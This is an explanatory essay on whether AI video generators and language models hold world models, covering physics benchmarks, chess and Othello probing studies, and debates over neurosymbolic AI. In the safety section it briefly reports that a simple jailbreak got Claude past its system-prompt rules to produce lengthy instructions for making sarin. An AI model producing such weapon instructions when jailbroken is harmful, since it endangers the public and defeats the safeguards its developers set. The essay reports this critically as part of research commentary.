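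ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. The lowest score was 18.81. The test included no version of Sora or Veo.

Most measures give partial credit, so a score of 57.76 doesn't mean that 58 percent of the clips were right. In one pendulum test, a relation that is off by 20 percent earns half marks. Simulated clips that obeyed the laws averaged 97.53 for physics, so high scores are possible. The scores ranked pairs of clips the same way as a human rater 52 percent of the time, and human raters agreed with each other 57 percent of the time, so small gaps between models' scores mean little.

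Free fall is the most revealing of the 40 experiments. A ball released from rest falls four times as far in two seconds as in one. Every free-fall clip passed the coherence check, yet the average score was only 26.61, more than half of it for coherence. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes clips by Seedance and Wan in which the ball falls at nearly constant speed (*Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分*, 2026). Slow motion can't explain this, because a ball shown in slow motion still speeds up as it falls, only over more frames.

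All eight models scored above 93 on an experiment in which water had to settle at the same level in connected vessels. When floating ice melts, the water level should stay the same, and Gao and colleagues gave Seedance 95.61 for this, while no other model got more than 15. If the ice has a stone frozen inside it, the level should drop when the ice melts and the stone sinks, but all eight models got zero for physics on this experiment.

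### Which errors have become rarer

None of these benchmarks directly counts vanishing people or extra wolf pups. The coherence check by Gao and colleagues comes closest, since it marks a clip down when objects disappear or its continuity breaks. In the easy experiments 89.4 percent of clips passed, but in the hard ones, which include collisions and melting, only 56.9 percent did. Some clips failed for other reasons, such as the required event never happening. Gao and colleagues also used the scores to sort the experiments into easy and hard, so part of the gap comes from the sorting. Even so, objects in a simple scene now mostly persist, which fits the improvement OpenAI claimed.

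Video generators still make the old errors in more demanding scenes. *Principia*, a benchmark from September 2026, includes clips in which a third ball appears while two are falling, a ball disappears in flight, and rolling cylinders turn into other objects. Like Marcus's examples, these are selected failures, so they don't show how common such errors are.

*Apple-π* (2026) found that video generators handled single laws, such as gravity or the conservation of momentum, better than sequences in which one event affects the next. If a ball rolls off a ledge and hits another ball, the outcome of the collision depends on the first ball's position and speed at the end of its fall. A physics engine keeps those values stored and can look them up. Of the newer results, this one best supports Marcus's view that generators lack a stable record of things.

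Video generators still get gravity wrong, but less obviously. In 2024 a generated video showed a chair floating, while in 2026 a generated ball fell at the wrong rate. Few viewers would notice the second error, but a robot that relied on the video to catch a ball would miss.

All of these benchmarks score finished clips. Interactive generators, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produce the scene while a user moves through it. They come closer to a world model in the predictive sense because they respond to actions. Keeping track of hidden objects, like the ball behind the screen, is also harder for them, because the user can look away at any moment and no caption describes what should be there when the user looks back. A good Physics-IQ score is weak evidence that a generator can do this, because the camera in Physics-IQ never moves.

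Sceptics whose case Motamed and colleagues set out argue that a system that only watches has trouble telling causes from coincidences, because it can't try something and see what happens, as a child does with toys. The survey *World Models* treats whether watching video can be enough as an open question.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, including the app and the version for developers, and the product ended on 26 April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computers, and that Sora was consuming significant computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The app's downloads had fallen 45 percent by January. OpenAI kept the research team, which now works on "world simulation research to advance robotics".

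Neither decision is evidence of how well video generators model physics. A generator with perfect physics could still cost more to run than it earns, and companies often fund research that fails. The robotics work could provide evidence if robots that plan their movements with such a simulator get the results it predicted.

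## Marcus's 2025 case about language models, and the replies

In June 2025 Marcus extended his argument from video generators to large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argued that they lack an explicit world model, meaning a stable record of particular things, and that this is as central to their failures as weak reasoning.

### Stating the rules and breaking them

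Marcus's main example is chess, which has fixed rules and a vast written record. He grants that a language model can play the opening by statistics alone. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, the reply Nc6 is one of the most common in print, and a program can produce it without representing the board. But by the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, so copying stops working. Language models then start making illegal moves, he writes.

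They do this even though they can state the rules. ChatGPT correctly told Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game that a reader sent him.

Marcus asked Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, to try OpenAI's newer reasoning model, o3. Acher found that he could force an illegal move, once after four moves and once after six, and he saw "no apparent progress in chess" among general reasoning models. In one position o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its king from the black queen. Acher was trying to provoke errors, so his results don't show how often o3 makes them in normal play. Four moves is also well short of the middle game, so either Acher left the known openings very early or memorised openings help a model avoid illegal moves less than Marcus supposed.

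Marcus contrasts this with Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Stockfish stores the board explicitly, updates it after every move, and uses it with the rules of chess to generate the possible moves. A neural network then helps evaluate them. A move that is impossible on the stored board is never a candidate, even in an unusual position.

### Errors outside chess, and safety

Marcus applies the same diagnosis to a wide range of errors. ChatGPT called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although Wikipedia and many other pages say he was born in Los Angeles. Marcus argues that the network doesn't store its information about Shearer in any single place, so it reconstructs an answer from fragments each time. When he played tic-tac-toe against Grok 3, using the letters y and z in place of X and O, Grok lost in four moves and kept playing. In Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic's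 model Claude ran a small shop, Claude said it would stop offering discount codes but was offering them again within days.

The shop is the best of these examples because an explicit record of decisions would have helped there. The tic-tac-toe result comes from a few games against one model, and Marcus acknowledges that o3 might have done better.

He also ties the argument to AI safety. Developers give a chatbot a system prompt, a hidden text that precedes every conversation and sets rules for it. Claude's system prompt told it not to provide information that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Yet Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, reported that a simple jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around such rules, got it to produce page after page on making sarin, a nerve agent. According to Marcus, Claude can't reliably follow its instructions because it can't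 relate the words in them to a model of biology or of its own conversation.

The failure is real, but this explanation is doubtful. People who understand the world well also get talked into breaking rules. An explicit record of the conversation would help only if something correctly judged which requests were dangerous, and jailbreaks target that judgment. The chess example supports a narrower worry, that a model can state a rule and still break it in an unfamiliar situation.

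### Boards inside networks

Marcus allowed one exception. The "only solid result" he had seen of a network maintaining a full model of even modest complexity came from the board game Othello, and as far as he knew nobody had achieved the same for a more complicated game.

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of the squares played, without giving it the board or the rules. In new games, its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02 percent when the researchers left out of training every game that began with a particular one of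 the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probes misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for probes on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. They picked a square with a white disc and adjusted the network's internal activity in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to black. Changing one disc alters which moves are legal. When the network finished its calculation, its predictions had changed to match the altered board, even though it had received the same list of moves.

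These probes were slightly more complex than linear probes, the simplest kind, which had failed. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work too if they classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

Marcus was right that the Othello result is solid, but he overlooked a similar result for chess that was already fifteen months old. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million human games, one character at a time. Its moves were legal 99.8 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

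Linear probes identified what stood on a square with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for an untrained network. Karvonen also edited the network's internal representation of the board to delete a piece that the network was about to move. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5 percent to 92 percent.

This internal board is less reliable than Stockfish's. If errors fell on squares independently, 99.6 percent accuracy would mean at least one error on more than a fifth of boards. Deleting one pawn also made the network's record of the other pawns less distinct.

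Karvonen's results also make it harder to infer from bad play that a network lacks a world model. When games began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting fell from about 70 percent to 17 percent, much as Marcus would expect in strange positions. But adding a pattern associated with strong players to the network's activity raised the win rate to 43 percent. Karvonen suggests that some of the bad play was imitation, because after random moves the network predicts what weak players would do next.

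These experiments refute Marcus's sweeping statement that language models "never induce proper worlds of anything", since a network that learns to predict the next move can form an internal representation of the board and use it. They are much weaker evidence about general chatbots. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report finding representations of the Othello board in seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, but they too trained the models on Othello. When a network is trained on only one game, tracking the board improves almost every prediction it makes. But chess is a tiny part of a chatbot's training text, and none of these studies looked for a representation of a chessboard in a chatbot.

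### Good predictions from a bad map

Even in a narrow domain, accurate predictions don't guarantee a coherent model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by training networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. Closing 1 percent of the streets cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

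Their test of coherence checked whether a network allowed the same onward journeys after two different routes to the same junction, as a network with a proper map would. They ran the equivalent test on two Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games failed.

A second study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), ran a similar experiment with planets. A network trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' positions well. The researchers then trained it further to predict the forces on them, and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

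The difference from Othello is probably in which errors the training penalizes. A network that represents one disc wrongly in a random Othello game will soon predict an illegal move, but a network can extend a smooth orbit quite accurately without representing force at all. So world models do emerge from prediction, but only as far as the predictions require them. This counts against both the hope that scale alone will produce them everywhere and Marcus's claim that they don't emerge at all.

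### How good does a world model have to be?

In 2022 Scott Alexander answered an earlier form of Marcus's argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Marcus had collected absurd answers from GPT-3 and concluded that it lacked cognitive models of the world. Alexander replied that human thought is messy pattern-matching, which only approximates a world model even when it goes well. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. He argued that children grow out of such mistakes without gaining a new part of the brain, so the mistakes can't show that a system needs a new part.

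Alexander thought the odds were close to 50-50 that pattern-matching would scale up to human-level reasoning, and he objected mainly to Marcus's certainty that it would not. One child is a small sample, but the logical point is still valid.

Chess is a better example for Marcus than GPT-3's odd answers, because people who know the rules follow them almost without error. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) describes an experiment in which novices and experts had to spot checks on a board. Both groups made errors less than 1 percent of the time, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. But they could see the board, while a chatbot that receives only a list of moves is closer to someone playing blindfold. Most casual players would soon lose track under those conditions too.

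Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable general agent must contain a world model, in the predictive sense of the term. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, and that the environment has a finite number of states, unchanging rules, and a way to get from any state to any other. A single game of chess doesn't meet the last condition, because pawns can't move backwards.

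The theorem is also of little use for judging weak agents. For an event with a 50 percent chance and goals of 51 steps, the error bound is 1 for an agent that may fall 99 percent short of the best possible success rate. That bound is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A model that keeps making illegal moves may therefore lack a meaningful world model, as Marcus says. The error bound tightens as models get better at long tasks.

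### Chess and mathematics in 2026

Pleiss and colleagues tested Marcus's central observation directly. They gave models 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves and 500 boards with the pieces scattered at random. With as little reasoning as its settings allowed, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2 percent of the well-known openings, 8.2 percent of the positions reached by random moves and 51.6 percent of the scattered boards. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 percent, although nearly half of the moves counted as illegal were answers that the software couldn't read as a definite move.

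The rules are the same on every board, so this is strong evidence that the models' grasp of them depends on how familiar the position is. But the prompt stated where every piece stood, so the models failed to apply the rules rather than losing track of the game. An explicit record of the board alone would not fix that. With more reasoning, GPT-5's rate of illegal moves on the scattered boards fell from at least 70 percent to a little over 10 percent.

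In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) let models ask for a list of legal moves at any time. Models without special training in reasoning still lost 72 percent of their games against an opponent that moved at random because they failed to follow instructions. Reasoning models lost 24 percent of their games this way, and o3 at medium reasoning effort won all 30 of its games.

Newer models do better over whole games. ChessBenchLLM's leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes models released up to November 2026. GPT-6 Astra at high effort made a legal move on the first attempt 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 98.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 86.9 percent for GPT-4, from 2023. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort reached 99.8 percent, with an estimated rating typical of a strong club player, but it played only 13 games.

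A model whose moves are legal 99.5 percent of the time would still attempt an illegal move in about one 40-move game in five, assuming independent errors, while Stockfish would never attempt one. According to ChessBenchLLM, the benchmark also gives models the current board every turn, so it doesn't test whether they can track a game from the moves alone.

On the leaderboard, o3, the model that Acher caught making errors, scores 99.2 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a non-reasoning model released in September 2023, scores 99.6 percent, so the leaderboard also doesn't show steady progress from a low start. At least one general language model, when shown the board, could therefore play almost entirely legal chess well before Marcus wrote that such models never grasp the game.

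Mathematics is harder to reconcile with Marcus's claim that everything language models do is "through mimicry". In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which had no existing proof to imitate. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against explicit rules. The Lean version came a day after the models found the proof, so Lean was used to check the proof, not to find it.

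Writing a long proof requires keeping track of objects and assumptions from start to finish, which is much of what Marcus says language models can't do. But the proof doesn't show that the network keeps a stable internal record. A model that reasons in writing can reread its own text, which can partly substitute for one.

### When the model can run code

Marcus responds to such successes by arguing that the systems are no longer pure language models. In July 2025, he argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that models which write and run code vindicate his case for combining neural networks with symbols.

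In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus recounts a 2025 finding by Apple researchers about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Language models could solve it with a few disks but broke down with more. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023, and a model that writes them all out can make a mistake on any one of them. The model can instead write a short program that works for any number of disks, and the computer running it keeps track of which disk is on which peg.

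Marcus held this position before the later successes. His June essay called external tools a partial workaround and described Stockfish as a neurosymbolic hybrid. When someone asked on X why he considered the labs' use of such tools a failure, Marcus replied "I don't!" and pointed to his praise for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, which he wrote with Vaishak Belle of the University of Edinburgh, also argues against the view that "scaling is all you need".

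Richard Sutton, a Turing prize winner and the best-known advocate of general learning methods over hand-built knowledge, disagrees. In an article in Scientific American, he says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Code-writing models don't settle this dispute. Sutton can claim the Hanoi program as a success for learning, because the network learned to write it, and Marcus can still claim it as a success for symbols.

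This makes Marcus's claim hard to test on complete products. If success with tools supports neurosymbolic AI and failure without tools shows that networks lack world models, no product can be evidence against him. Researchers can test the claim by removing the extra parts. Queen, a chess-playing language model from Princeton, has a rating of 2697 with a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero inside it and 514 without, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). The skill clearly came from the Leela network, not the language model. Because the Leela network is also a neural network, a hybrid's success isn't always evidence for symbolic AI.

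A fair test of Marcus's claim about chess would give a model only the list of moves, with no board or code, and take the game into positions nobody has played. If he is right, illegal moves should stay common as models grow. He would need to say in advance whether the model may write out the board in its reasoning, since he could otherwise count that as a symbolic tool too.
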